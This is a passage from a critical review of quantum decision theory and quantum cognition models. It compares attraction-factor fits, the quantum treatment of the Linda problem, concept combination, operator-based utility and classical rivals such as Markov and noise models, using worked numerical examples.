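Cumulative prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point, which can be hard to identify outside a laboratory. *Quantum decision theory augments rank-dependent expected utility and cumulative prospect theory* (Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette, 2021) also considers rank-dependent utility theory, which values a person's final wealth instead. The working paper *Estimation and Comparison Between Rank-Dependent Expected Utility, Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Sornette, Ferro and Kovalenko, 2021) reports that adding an attraction factor, q, improved the fit of both classical models to all participants' choices taken together. The version based on cumulative prospect theory performed best. A better group fit is weak evidence by itself, because a model that can set q to zero always fits at least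 as well as the same model without q.

In an earlier thesis on the same Berlin data, *Horse-race between decision-making models*, however, Ferro (2018) found that the rank-dependent version with an attraction factor described most individuals better. The best utility factor therefore depends on whether one models the group or its members.

Sornette supervised Ferro's thesis and co-authored the other fitted studies and the one by Favre and colleagues. Zhang and Kjellström, who worked at KTH in Stockholm, provide a test from outside the founding group in *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory* (2021). They used data that Adele Diederich and colleagues had collected. Participants chose between a certain number of points and a gamble, usually with the same average payoff. The experimenters described the certain option either as keeping points or as losing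 them, allowed one or three seconds for an answer, and sometimes set a minimum score.

Zhang and Kjellström built the attraction factor from four influences: the wording, the time limit, the result of the previous gamble and the points still needed. They estimated the parameters separately for each person. To test predictions, they divided the choices into six blocks, fitted the model to five and predicted the sixth, repeating this for every block.

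| Model | 19 people, 960 choices each | 55 people, 624 choices each |
|---|---|---|
| No attraction factor | 75.7% correct | 67.7% correct |
| Wording and time limit | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| All four influences | 81.2% | 72.4% |

These gains in predicting individuals are much larger than those in the Berlin data. However, the model without an attraction factor could not use the wording, the time limit or the other two influences. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, had the same information as the full model and got 80.0% right in the first dataset. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the additional information rather than from the way the quantum model combines it. The blocks also contained similar or identical problems, so this again did not test the model on new kinds of choice.

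### How much the projectors contribute

The vectors supply one part of the fitted models, the limit on the size of the attraction factor q. Kovalenko and colleagues assume that each lottery has two components in the person's mind. If these contribute x and y to the utility factor f, then f = x + y, and the interference between them is q = 2√(xy) cos Δ for some angle Δ. Since 2√(xy) is never larger than x + y, the size of q cannot exceed f. The attraction factors of the two lotteries are equal and opposite, so neither can exceed the smaller utility factor in size, which is why the formula for q contains min(f(A), f(B)).

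The upper limit on q is f when there are two components and 2f when there are three. This limit contradicts the quarter law whenever one utility factor is below 0.25. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the two components are the other player's possible moves, and the utility factor for cooperating was 0.095. With q limited to 0.095 as well, at most 19% of people could cooperate when they do not know the other player's move, but 37% did. The quarter law predicted this result well only because it does not include the limit.

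The rest of the fitted models comes from outside quantum theory. Quantum theory does not determine the angle Δ, so Kovalenko and colleagues replace its cosine with the tanh formula, and Zhang and Kjellström do the same. The value function and probability weights come from prospect theory, and the logit rule comes from classical models of choice. Writing p as f + q adds nothing by itself, because any probability can be written this way by defining q as p − f.

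A classical model could include the same aversion to large losses by adding it inside the logit rule:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.37 × 1.13 − k(R(A) − R(B)))).

For the lottery pair above, k = 2.3 gives the same probability of 0.48. This model has as many parameters as the quantum one but no interference. Kovalenko and colleagues did not compare their model with a model like this, and Zhang and Kjellström did not add their four influences to the classical model. Their results are good evidence that large losses and wording affect choices, but do not show that these effects work through interference.

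Kovalenko and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one particular utility factor together with one particular attraction factor, and they recommend trying others. In his 2023 review, Yukalov lists the objection that quantum models need outside assumptions to produce numbers. This objection applies to all these models, and he does not answer it, though he answers several of the sceptics' other objections.

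## What other quantum-probability models represent by projectors

In Yukalov and Sornette's theory, a projector represents an alternative together with the feelings associated with it, and only the feelings interfere. Other researchers use projectors to represent answers to questions, membership of a category or the results that decide a bet. What the projectors represent affects what can interfere and what the model predicts. Busemeyer and Pothos's work is the largest body of research. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reviews models of this kind for judgement, memory, perception and several other areas.

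### Superpositions of alternatives

In Busemeyer and Pothos's models, a projector stands for an answer to a question, such as "yes, she is happy". These models have no second space for feelings, so any interference comes from the answers. Yukalov objects to models like these with the example of a customer who asks for a superposition of a banana and an apple.

The calculation behind the objection combines two alternatives into one vector, c₁|A₁⟩ + c₂|A₂⟩. The probability of observing this combination is

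|c₁|²p(A₁) + |c₂|²p(A₂) + 2Re(c₁*c₂ρ₁₂),

where Re takes the real part and ρ₁₂ is the off-diagonal entry of the density operator for the two alternatives. The last term is the interference between them. In the earlier fruit example, the vector |H⟩ halfway between apple and pear was such a combination. Yukalov is right that no fruit on the stall corresponds to it.

The superposition in these models, though, describes the customer, not the fruit. Pothos and Busemeyer, in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, consider a person whose state is a|happy⟩ + b|unhappy⟩. On their account, this state is indefinite, and she entertains both possibilities without having committed to either. When asked whether she is happy, she forms an answer she did not have before. Yukalov's density operator also has off-diagonal entries between alternatives, so his theory allows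 undecided states of this kind too.

A projector onto a superposition also makes sense if the vector represents an answer to a second question. In the example about luck and the gamble, "feels lucky" is an equal superposition of "takes the gamble" and "declines", but an experimenter who asks about luck is not asking for a mixture of taking and declining. Yukalov's objection therefore applies only when the modeller cannot name the second question.

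### The Linda problem

The best-known model of this kind concerns a story that Tversky and Kahneman used in 1983. In it, Linda studied philosophy at a liberal university and was active in the anti-nuclear movement. People judge how likely it is that she is now a feminist, a bank teller, or both. They typically commit the conjunction fallacy, judging "feminist and bank teller" more likely than "bank teller". Many also commit a disjunction fallacy, judging "feminist or bank teller" less likely than "feminist".

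In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) represent each answer about Linda by a projector and the beliefs the story creates by a state vector. The squared length of the state vector's projection is the probability one person would estimate, not the share of people who would give an answer.

In a two-dimensional version of the model, |F⟩ = (1, 0) stands for "feminist" and (0, 1) for "not a feminist". The vector for "bank teller" is at 2π/5, or 72 degrees, to |F⟩, so |B⟩ = (0.309, 0.951). After the story, the state is (0.987, −0.1564), which is close to "feminist".

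The inner product of |B⟩ with the state has two parts:

0.987 × 0.309 − 0.1564 × 0.951 = 0.305 − 0.149 = 0.156.

Its square, 0.024, is the probability of "bank teller". If the person first accepts that Linda is a feminist, only the first part remains, and the probability of "feminist, then bank teller" is 0.305² = 0.093. The conjunction is therefore almost four times as likely as "bank teller" alone.

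The difference comes from interference. Squaring the two parts separately and adding them gives 0.093 + 0.022 = 0.115. Squaring their sum adds the term −2 × 0.305 × 0.149 = −0.091, which lowers the probability to 0.024. The conjunction fallacy occurs whenever this term is negative and larger in size than the probability of "not a feminist, then bank teller", here 0.022.

Busemeyer and colleagues interpret the calculation psychologically. Someone who has just read the story can hardly imagine Linda as a bank teller. Once they think of her simply as a feminist, they set aside many of the story's details, and they can more easily imagine her as a bank teller because feminists can have all sorts of jobs.

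For "feminist or bank teller", the model calculates the probability that Linda is neither and subtracts it from 1. In the example, the probability of "not a bank teller, then not a feminist" is 0.976 × 0.095 = 0.093, so the disjunction has a probability of 0.91. This is lower than the 0.98 for "feminist", so the same vectors give both fallacies. They also put the four judgements in the same order as the averages that Morier and Borgida reported in 1984:

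| Event | Two-dimensional example | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.02 | 0.26 |

### Which question comes first

The result depends on the order of the two projections. If the person considers "bank teller" first, the probability of both is 0.024 × 0.095 = 0.002. This order cannot produce the fallacy, whatever the vectors, because the probability of "bank teller" is multiplied by a number no greater than 1. The experimenter asks a single question about "feminist and bank teller" and does not tell people which part to consider first. A critic can therefore object that the modeller picks the order that produces the fallacy.

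Busemeyer and colleagues reply that, as a general rule, people start with the more likely event. They argue that a likely event matches the story better, so its features come to mind faster, and that people tend to look for confirmation. They add that other theories of judgement assume people consider the most important cue first. When one event causes the other, as when a higher cigarette tax reduces teenage smoking, they assume that people start with the cause. For the disjunction, the general rule implies that people start with "not a bank teller", which is more likely than "not a feminist".

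The rule is an addition to quantum theory, but some evidence supports it. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues had one group judge the unlikely event before the conjunction and another judge the conjunction first. The first group's average estimates were 0.14 for the event and 0.17 for the conjunction, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group's were 0.18 for the event and 0.26 for the conjunction, a significant difference. Busemeyer and colleagues explain that people who have already estimated the unlikely event start from that estimate when they judge the conjunction.

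State reduction cannot explain this effect, because Busemeyer and colleagues assume that estimating a probability, unlike reaching a firm conclusion, leaves the person undecided. They also think people probably go back to the story before each new judgement, which resets the state. The earlier estimate therefore matters only because people reuse it. A simpler explanation would work equally well. Someone who has just written down 14% for "bank teller" may notice that the conjunction should not be higher.

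A more direct test is to look for order effects and conjunction fallacies in the same experiment, since in the model both come from non-commuting projectors. According to Pothos and Busemeyer's 2022 review, Yearsley and Trueblood found in 2018 that the two occurred together and that the fallacies stayed within the quantum model's limits.

### Problems with the two-dimensional version

In the two-dimensional example, someone who concludes that Linda is not a feminist has the state (0, 1), and the probability of "bank teller" is then 0.951² = 0.90. This is far too high, since few women who are not feminists work as bank tellers. The plane has no extra dimension for other jobs, so a vector far from "feminist" has to be close to "not a feminist".

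The example also fits the data poorly. Morier and Borgida's averages imply a conditional probability of 0.36/0.83 = 0.43 for "bank teller" after "feminist". With real vectors in a plane, "bank teller" alone would have a probability of either 0.08 or 0.83, but people gave it 0.26. Complex components can reproduce the 0.26, but the model then gives 0.68 for the disjunction, which people put at 0.60. This agrees with the survey results, in which rank-one projectors failed most of Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' tests.

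In reply, Pothos and Busemeyer call the plane a toy version of the model. Busemeyer and colleagues allow subspaces of any size. In one illustration, the question about feminism makes a person think about whether Linda is a feminist, young or old, and gay or straight. These features have eight combinations, so the space has eight dimensions, and "feminist" takes up four of them. The question about her job uses different axes in the same space, one for each combination of four professions and two salary levels, so "bank teller" takes up two dimensions. A person who combined all five features would need 64 dimensions.

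A larger space removes the absurd result for women who are not feminists, but it also gives the modeller many more angles to choose. In the 2011 article, Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the interference must be negative because it makes "bank teller" less likely, rather than calculating it from the Linda story. This is close to assuming what they want to explain.

Some predictions hold for subspaces of any size, however:

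- With the likelier event first, the conjunction can never be more likely than that event. When Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen paired a likely event (0.77) with an unlikely one (0.23), people gave the conjunction 0.38, which lies between them. People occasionally rate a conjunction above both events, which Busemeyer and colleagues put down to random error.
- An event and its negation have orthogonal projectors, so the probability of "A and not A" is zero. If people simply averaged the two probabilities, they would make a large error here. In experiments, errors shrink greatly when the events exclude each other.
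- The fallacy requires the likely event to make the unlikely one more probable. In the example, accepting that Linda is a feminist raises the probability of "bank teller" from 0.024 to 0.095. Fisk found in 2002 that a positive dependence of this kind generally makes the fallacy more common.

The model concerns how people think about the questions, and its projectors need not commute even when the facts are compatible, as with a Scandinavian's hair and eye colour, which anyone can check at the same time. Pothos and Busemeyer accept that people who commit the fallacy about blond hair and blue eyes are making a mistake, and they describe it as treating compatible questions as incompatible. Busemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the errors disappear after people have direct experience with pairs of events. This fits the earlier suggestion that familiarity leads people to represent answers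 jointly.

### Categorising before deciding

The same mathematics applies when people make decisions instead of estimating probabilities. In the face experiment described earlier, the attack rate for narrow faces was 0.69 when participants did not categorise the face first and 0.59 when they did. The projectors represent the categories "good" and "bad" and the actions "attack" and "withdraw". The two categories interfere when participants are not asked to categorise the face.

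The attack rates were 0.41 after "good" and 0.63 after "bad", so participants must have called about 18% of the faces good. If nobody asks about the category, the quantum model adds an interference term:

p(attack) = 0.18 × 0.41 + 0.82 × 0.63 + 2√(0.18 × 0.41 × 0.82 × 0.63) cos θ = 0.59 + 0.39 cos θ.

An attack rate of 69% requires cos θ to be about 0.255, so the phase θ is 1.31 radians, or 75 degrees. A phase of 1.31π radians would make the interference negative and give an attack rate of only 37%. The vector components must be complex, because real ones allow only cos θ = 1 or −1, which give attack rates of 98% and 20%.

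The fit is only approximate in two dimensions, because the two conditional probabilities add up to 1.04 instead of 1. The mismatch appears when one calculates the probability of withdrawing with the same phase. The interference must now have the opposite sign:

0.18 × 0.59 + 0.82 × 0.37 − 2√(0.18 × 0.59 × 0.82 × 0.37) × 0.255 = 0.318.

The probabilities of attacking and withdrawing then add up to 1.008. The modeller can fix this by changing the conditional probabilities to 0.39 and 0.61, but the attack rate after categorising is then 57% instead of 59%, which is a small error.

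The calculation does not predict the 0.69 either, because the phase is derived from that number. Pothos and Busemeyer's review describes a 2016 model by Wang and Busemeyer that is meant to predict such results. It builds the projectors from the payoffs in the task and from cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to bring their beliefs and actions into line. These assumptions determine the sign and size of the interference. Pothos and Busemeyer used the same approach in 2009 for the prisoner's dilemma, where Yukalov relies on the quarter law and an attraction towards cooperation. Wang and Busemeyer's assumptions use more details of the task than Yukalov's do, so their predictions can change with the payoffs.

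In a footnote, Tull and Ozawa warn against confusing two uses of the word "interference". An interference effect is a pattern in data, here the gap between 0.69 and 0.59. Interference in the sense of superposition is one possible explanation for it.

### Concepts as states

The physicist Diederik Aerts and his colleagues use the state vector to represent the state of a concept, such as "pet", instead of the state of a person. The context in which people meet the concept changes its state. A projector M represents a judgement that a particular item belongs to the concept.

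These models address how people judge examples of combined concepts. People rate a goldfish as a better example of a "pet fish" than of a "pet" or a "fish". They also rate an ashtray as a better example of "home furnishings" than of "home furnishings or furniture". If categories were ordinary sets, every member of "pet fish" would also be a member of "pet", and adding "or furniture" could never exclude anything.

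In Aerts's basic model, |pet⟩ and |fish⟩ are perpendicular vectors and the combined concept has the state (|pet⟩ + |fish⟩)/√2. The Born rule gives the item's membership as

μ(pet fish) = ½(μ(pet) + μ(fish)) + Re⟨pet|M|fish⟩.

Suppose people give an item a membership of 0.6 for "pet" and 0.7 for "fish". Without interference, the membership of "pet fish" would be the average, 0.65. An interference term of 0.25 raises it to 0.90, and a negative term lowers it, as with the ashtray.

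Here the two concepts themselves interfere, and their superposition has an obvious meaning, the one named by the phrase "pet fish". The model's weakness is that the interference differs for each item and the formula does not determine its size. In this example the size cannot exceed √(0.4 × 0.3) = 0.35, so the model allows any membership from 0.30 to almost 1, and a single rating tests very little. Aerts later combined this model with an ordinary conjunction, in which people judge the item against each concept separately. The combined model uses Fock space, which joins spaces of different sizes, and has more weights to estimate.

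### Utility as an operator

The models so far change how people form judgements. Some economists instead put people's preferences into the operators. Pierfrancesco La Mura's *Projective Expected Utility* (2009) represents a lottery by a vector whose components are the square roots of its probabilities. A self-adjoint matrix U replaces the utility function, and the value of a lottery |x⟩ is ⟨x|U|x⟩. Written out, this is

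Σᵢ pᵢUᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ √(pᵢpⱼ) Uᵢⱼ.

The first sum is ordinary expected utility. The second depends on how the person feels about being uncertain between two particular outcomes. If U is diagonal, the second sum is zero and the theory is the classical one.

The Allais paradox shows the effect of the second sum. Let the diagonal entries be 0 for nothing, 10 for one million dollars and 12 for five million. Suppose the person dislikes being uncertain between nothing and a prize, so the entries linking nothing to each prize are −1. The other off-diagonal entries are zero.

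| Lottery | Expected utility | Second sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million for certain | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10% chance of five million, 89% of one million, 1% of nothing | 10.1 | −0.25 | 9.85 |
| 11% chance of one million | 1.1 | −0.63 | 0.47 |
| 10% chance of five million | 1.2 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

The person takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second, as most people do.

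The same matrix has an implausible consequence for small probabilities. A free 1% chance of a million has an expected utility of 0.1, but the second sum is −2√(0.99 × 0.01) = −0.20. The total is −0.10, so the person would rather have nothing. Changing the numbers does not help, because √p is much larger than p when p is very small. If the entry linking nothing to a prize is positive, the person instead prefers an almost certain million to a guaranteed one. Any nonzero entry therefore makes the person turn down an obviously better option in some choice.

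In La Mura's theory, the projectors come from the eigenvectors of U, the vectors that U only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector represents an outcome that matters to the person choosing, and it may be a combination of the amounts of money on offer. A lottery's value is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by probabilities from the Born rule. These probabilities are used only to calculate the value, and the person always takes the lottery with the higher value. In Yukalov's theory, the person takes that lottery only with a certain probability.

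### Indeterminate types

In game theory, a player's type is the private information that determines what the player wants, and it is assumed to be fixed before the game begins. Ariane Lambert-Mogiliansky, Shmuel Zamir and Hervé Zwirn dropped this assumption in a 2009 article on type indeterminacy. In their model, the player's type is a state vector, and each projector stands for one of the choices in a particular decision situation. Making a choice changes the type by state reduction.

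This is the projector model of the earlier sections, applied to preferences. It predicts that a choice can affect a later one even if the two are unrelated. Suppose that a player is certain to share a sum of money equally, and that the axes for a different game lie at 45 degrees to those for the sharing game. If the player makes a move in the different game first, the probability of sharing equally falls from 1 to 0.5. This happens even if the first game has no payoffs and reveals nothing about the other player. If the player had a fixed type, such a game would not change the probability.

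The possible choices in the first game interfere when nobody plays it. Lambert-Mogiliansky and her colleagues think this explains why people's preferences seem to depend on how and when they are asked. The test is the same as for survey questions. It also has the same difficulty, because an earlier game can change a player's mood or sense of fairness, which could explain the effect without projectors.

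### Options as operators

Vladimir Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky developed a non-classical version of expected utility theory, in which the uncertainty concerns the object a person is betting on. Each projector Pᵢ represents one possible result of a test. An option that pays xᵢ for result Pᵢ is the self-adjoint operator A = ΣxᵢPᵢ, and its expected utility is Tr(ρA). The state ρ here represents the person's beliefs about the object instead of their disposition to choose. In a later article with Vassili Vergopoulos, they proved that people whose choices stay consistent when new information arrives must update their beliefs by state reduction.

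For example, an investor may ask whether a company is profitable or whether it is well run. Let "profitable" lie along the horizontal axis, "well run" along the diagonal, and the investor's beliefs be (0.8, 0.6). A bet that pays 100 euros if a test finds the company profitable has an expected value of 64 euros. The same bet on "well run" has an expected value of 98 euros.

*Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) extends this idea and drops the requirement that the agent has a definite state. Its options are Hermitian (self-adjoint) operators, and an option's possible rewards are its eigenvalues. The agent can accept an option, reject it or remain undecided. Rules of rationality then determine which other options the agent has to accept. The framework also includes ordinary bets and covers both classical and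 quantum probability.

Projectors have a separate role in this theory, representing events that determine whether a bet is called off. If P is the projector for an event, the operator PAP describes the option A called off unless the event occurs. Once the agent learns that the event has occurred, it is indifferent between any two options with the same called-off version. For an agent with a state ρ, this agrees with state reduction, because Tr(ρPAP) = Tr(PρPA).

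One of the rules is that an agent who accepts two options must also accept their sum. This is natural for ordinary bets, since a person can hold both. It is harder to justify when the operators do not commute. Suppose each of the investor's two bets costs 50 euros, so each one wins or loses 50. Holding both gives a total of 100, 0 or −100 euros. But the sum of the two operators has the eigenvalues 71 and −71, so it describes a third bet, on a different test, whose payoffs match none of those totals. A physicist can often carry out such a test, but for the company, someone would have to explain what the third question is.

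Coussement and colleagues describe how a consistent agent should bet and do not try to predict how people choose, so their theory has no choice frequencies to compare with Yukalov's.

### Deriving the space from decisions

All these models assume a Hilbert space, but the statistician Inge Helland tries to derive it. *A new foundation of quantum decision theory* (Helland, 2023) begins with decision variables. If a person can take one of r actions, the decision variable has r possible values, one for each. The variable is accessible if the person can make the decision, and maximal if the person can make it but could not if it were any more complicated.

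Suppose a person faces two different maximal decisions, each with r actions, and the choice in one does not determine the choice in the other. By Helland's theorem, there is then an r-dimensional Hilbert space in which every accessible decision has a self-adjoint operator whose eigenvalues are the possible values of the decision variable. For a maximal decision, each eigenvalue has a single direction, so the projectors have rank one. An eigenvector stands for a question together with a definite answer, such as "Which action will you take?" and "the third".

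*The final version of a recent approach towards quantum foundation* (Helland, 2026) simplifies the assumptions by dropping the hidden variable that the earlier version required. That variable was inaccessible to the person, and all the accessible variables could be calculated from it. The new version keeps the two maximal variables and adds some conditions on the symmetry of their values. The proof covers variables with at least three values, and Helland treats variables with two values separately.

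The derivation gives a possible reason for using rank-one projectors, which is that people are deciding at the limit of their abilities. That is an unusual way to describe a simple choice, such as between an apple and a banana, and it is unclear how an experimenter would measure whether a decision is maximal. When two decisions have different numbers of actions, Helland suggests adding artificial actions to one of them, so the number of dimensions depends partly on the modeller. The theorem also does not determine the probabilities. Helland needs further assumptions to obtain the Born rule, including that a hypothetical, perfectly rational being can model the person's motivations.

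Helland also restricts superpositions more than Busemeyer and Pothos do. In the 2026 article, a vector counts as a state only if it is an eigenvector of a meaningful operator, and Helland concedes that this may conflict with the usual principle that any superposition is a possible state. The rule allows the state (1/√2, 1/√2), in which a person is undecided about the gamble, because the same vector means that they are certain to feel lucky. It would allow the state (√0.5, √0.3, √0.2) in the fruit example only if the modeller could name another decision that the person had already settled.

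### The models compared

The table lists the main differences. For models whose projectors need not commute, the third column lists what interferes when the other question isn't asked.

| Model | What a projector stands for | What can interfere | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukalov and Sornette | An alternative with its feelings or uncertain events | The feelings or events | How often people choose each alternative |
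| Pothos and Busemeyer; Busemeyer and colleagues | An answer to a question | The answers to another question | Judged probabilities, order effects and failures of the law of total probability |
| Aerts | An item's membership of a concept | The concepts in a combination | Ratings of how well items fit combined concepts |
| La Mura | An outcome that matters to the person | The amounts of money in a lottery | Which lottery the person prefers |
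| Lambert-Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn | A choice in a decision situation | The choices in another situation | How an unrelated choice changes a later one |
| Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky | A result of a test on which a bet depends | The results of another test | Which bets a person prefers |
| Coussement and colleagues | An event that can call off a bet | The results of another measurement | Which bets a consistent agent must accept |
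| Helland | A definite answer to a decision | The answers to another maximal decision | Choice probabilities, once the modeller has specified the operators |

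## Comparing the model with classical ones

### What an order effect rules out

In a Bayesian model, the classical kind described earlier, answering does not change a person's mental state s. The probability of answering A and then B is

Σₛ p(s) p(A | s) p(B | s),

where p(s) is the share of people in state s. Asking the questions in the other order only swaps two factors in each term, so the total stays the same. An order effect therefore refutes every model of this kind. As Tull and Ozawa point out, most of the literature has compared projectors with Bayesian models, which is why order effects have looked like evidence against classical probability as a whole.

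Random-utility models, such as the logit rule used earlier for lotteries, add random noise to each option's utility and assume that the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the noise stays the same from one question to the next, each person's answers are fixed. If it changes, the answers vary, but the underlying utilities do not. The formula above covers both cases, so noise explains why people are inconsistent but not why the order of questions matters.

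A classical probability model can produce order effects if answering a question changes the respondent's state. For example, someone who has just called Clinton honest may think better of Gore as a result.

### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa's theorem that such a process can reproduce essentially any sequence of decisions, mentioned earlier, rests on an explicit construction. The simplest case is two yes-or-no questions in both orders. The person has one of three states: no answer yet, last answer "yes" or last answer "no". Each question moves the person to "yes" or "no", and the person reports the new state. The Clinton–Gore poll gives these probabilities of "yes":

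| State before the question | "Yes" to Clinton | "Yes" to Gore |
|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 0.535 | 0.762 |
| Last answer "yes" | 0.739 | 0.916 |
| Last answer "no" | 0.107 | 0.380 |

A person asked about Clinton first trusts both men with probability 0.535 × 0.916 = 0.490. If the Gore question comes first, the probability is 0.762 × 0.739 = 0.563. These two proportions and the other six match the poll exactly because the six numbers in the table are the poll's first-answer rates and conditional probabilities.

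The three states record the last answer but not which question it answered. If a pollster asked about Clinton twice in a row, someone who had said "yes" would say it again with probability only 0.739, as if the first question had been about Gore. Tull and Ozawa's larger version has nine states, which record "yes", "no" or "not yet asked" separately for each man. It fits the poll equally well, and in it people always repeat their earlier answers.

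For longer sequences, the state is the full list of questions and answers so far. If P(h) is the observed probability of a history h, the model gives the answer x next with probability P(h, x)/P(h). When these ratios are multiplied along a sequence, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the observed probability of the whole sequence, so the model reproduces the data.

The proof needs one condition, that the probability of an early answer does not depend on which questions come later. Tull and Ozawa call this no-signalling from the future. For example, the share of people who trust Clinton must be the same whether the interviewer then asks about Gore or stops. The condition could fail if people knew the list of questions in advance. It holds automatically when the data contain only two questions asked in both orders, because each first question is then always followed by the other.

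### A model without chance

The deterministic model described earlier has three types of people, who ignore, contradict or copy their first answer when they give their second. Ozawa and Khrennikov developed it in *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* (2020) after the psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov asked whether their previous model satisfied the QQ equality. With three types and two possible beliefs about each man, there are twelve states. A respondent's starting state is random, but chance plays no further part in how they answer.

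Ozawa and Khrennikov say that the model corrects for question order and recovers people's "genuine" opinions. The poll alone does not contain enough information for that. In fact, two of the three types are enough to fit it:

| | Second answer always the opposite | Second answer always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all respondents | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| Initially trust Clinton | 20.2% | 62.9% |
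| Initially trust Gore | 88.6% | 72.5% |

This version matches all eight proportions to within 0.2 percentage points, although nobody in it reports an independent opinion of the second man. The share of people who trusted both men before the interview could be anywhere from 29% to 53% and the answers would be the same, so estimating the "genuine" share requires further assumptions about the types.

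The same construction works for any two-question data that satisfy the QQ equality. The share of people whose answers differ gives the size of the first group, and the remaining proportions give the initial beliefs. This supports the argument in *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) that the equality can hold without quantum notions. That article also calls the Clinton and Gore ratings largely random, because two polls in October 1997 put Clinton ahead of Gore, by 56% to 47% and by 62% to 53%. This criticism doesn't address the order effect, which is a difference between two random halves of one poll.

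### Fit, constraints and the number of parameters

A defender of projectors can reply that a model able to fit any data predicts nothing. Tull and Ozawa largely accept this objection. Their general classical models store the data in their transition probabilities, so they explain little and need many parameters. Some models outside classical probability have the same weakness. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) reproduces the Clinton–Gore poll exactly with a model that also fits the Rose–Jackson poll, whose results violate the QQ equality.

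Projectors, in contrast, exclude some data that satisfy the QQ equality. Suppose everyone says "yes" to whichever question comes first and "no" to the other. The two answers differ in both orders, so the equality holds. The deterministic model allows this pattern, but projectors rule it out. If a person is certain to say "yes" to each question when it comes first, the state lies in both "yes" subspaces. Saying "yes" to one question then leaves the state unchanged, so the person must say "yes" to the other as well.

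Constraints also reduce the number of parameters. Suppose that researchers ask every pair from a list of yes-or-no questions in both orders. To describe the answers, they need:

| Model | 2 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model with unrestricted state changes | 6 | 190 |
| Bayesian model | 3 | 55 |
| Rank-one projectors in a complex plane, with a pure state | 3 | 19 |
| Repetition model with one repetition rate | 3 | 11 |

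The unrestricted model needs one first-answer probability for each question and two conditional probabilities for each ordered pair. The projector model needs only the directions of the state and of each "yes" vector. This gives it far fewer parameters than the unrestricted model, but the classical repetition model has even fewer. Parameter counts therefore favour constrained models, whether or not they are quantum.

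For two questions, a classical process with the same three parameters makes the same predictions as the rank-one projector model for any sequence of the questions. In this process, the first answers have the same probabilities as in the projector model, each answer matches the previous answer to the other question with a fixed probability c, and an immediate repeat gets the same answer. In Kang's classification, the rank-one model belongs to a family defined only by such fixed conditional probabilities.

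Adding a third question separates the quantum model from its classical copy, because the angles between the vectors constrain one another. If the "yes" vectors for A and B are 20 degrees apart, and those for B and C are too, then those for A and C can be at most 40 degrees apart. Answers to A and B, or to B and C, then match with probability cos²(20°) = 0.88, and answers to A and C must match with probability at least cos²(40°) = 0.59. The classical copy could set the probability for A and C to anything. A three-question survey could therefore test the geometry of the projectors in a way that a two-question survey cannot.

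The version of the projector model with the fewest parameters does not fit most survey data. The larger model fitted earlier to the Clinton–Gore poll uses four parameters (the weight of one plane, the angle between the axes and the direction of the state in each plane) to describe six free proportions, so for a single poll it is only slightly simpler than listing the proportions themselves.

### Noisy judgement as a rival

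It is fairer to compare constrained models on the same data. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020) did this for two-stage gambles like Tversky and Shafir's, comparing a logistic model, a Markov model and a quantum model. For order effects, the comparisons with repetition models described earlier gave mixed results.

For judgements of probability, the main noise-based rival is "probability theory plus noise", which Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014. On their account, people estimate a probability by recalling instances and counting how many fit the description. They misread each instance with some probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

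(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d,

which lies closer to 1/2 than P does. Costello and Watts allow more misreading for combined descriptions, such as "feminist and bank teller", than for simple ones.

The Linda problem gives a direct comparison with projectors. Suppose that d is 0.10 for simple descriptions and 0.31 for combined ones, and that the proportions in memory are 0.91 for "feminist", 0.20 for "bank teller" and 0.13 for both. By ordinary probability theory, the proportion for "feminist or bank teller" is 0.91 + 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.98. The two-dimensional quantum model with complex components can match the same three averages, which leaves the disjunction as the test:

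| Description | Noise model | Quantum model | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Bank teller | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Both models produce the conjunction and disjunction fallacies, and both overestimate the disjunction by the same amount. This agreement reflects a constraint the models share, not just the chosen numbers. In both models, the sum of the judgements of the two simple descriptions, minus the sum of the judgements of the two combined ones, must lie between 0 and the amount by which the two simple judgements add up to more than 1. Here that amount is 0.09, but the observed difference is 0.13, slightly too high for either model.

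These four averages therefore do not favour the quantum model over the noise model. The noise model has five adjustable parameters, while the quantum model has three, and it fits only if people misread almost a third of instances for combined descriptions, which seems high. It also predicts no order effects unless an earlier judgement changes what people recall, so experiments that measure order effects and conjunction fallacies together, like Yearsley and Trueblood's, are a better test of the two models.

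### Yukalov's objections to quantum models

Yukalov's 2023 review lists six objections to quantum models, most of which he eventually accepts. Three came up earlier: neurons are not quantum devices, the models contain quantities that nobody knows how to measure, and they make numerical predictions only with outside assumptions. Critics also say that treating quantum theory as a mere language yields superficial analogies that sometimes contradict the data, that a classical brain must have a classical description, and that Occam's razor favours a simpler classical explanation where one exists.

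Yukalov replies that quantum effects in the brain are unproven but not completely ruled out. His main, more modest defence is that working out the formal analogy between measurement and choice lets researchers compare the quantum and classical approaches and keep the simpler one.

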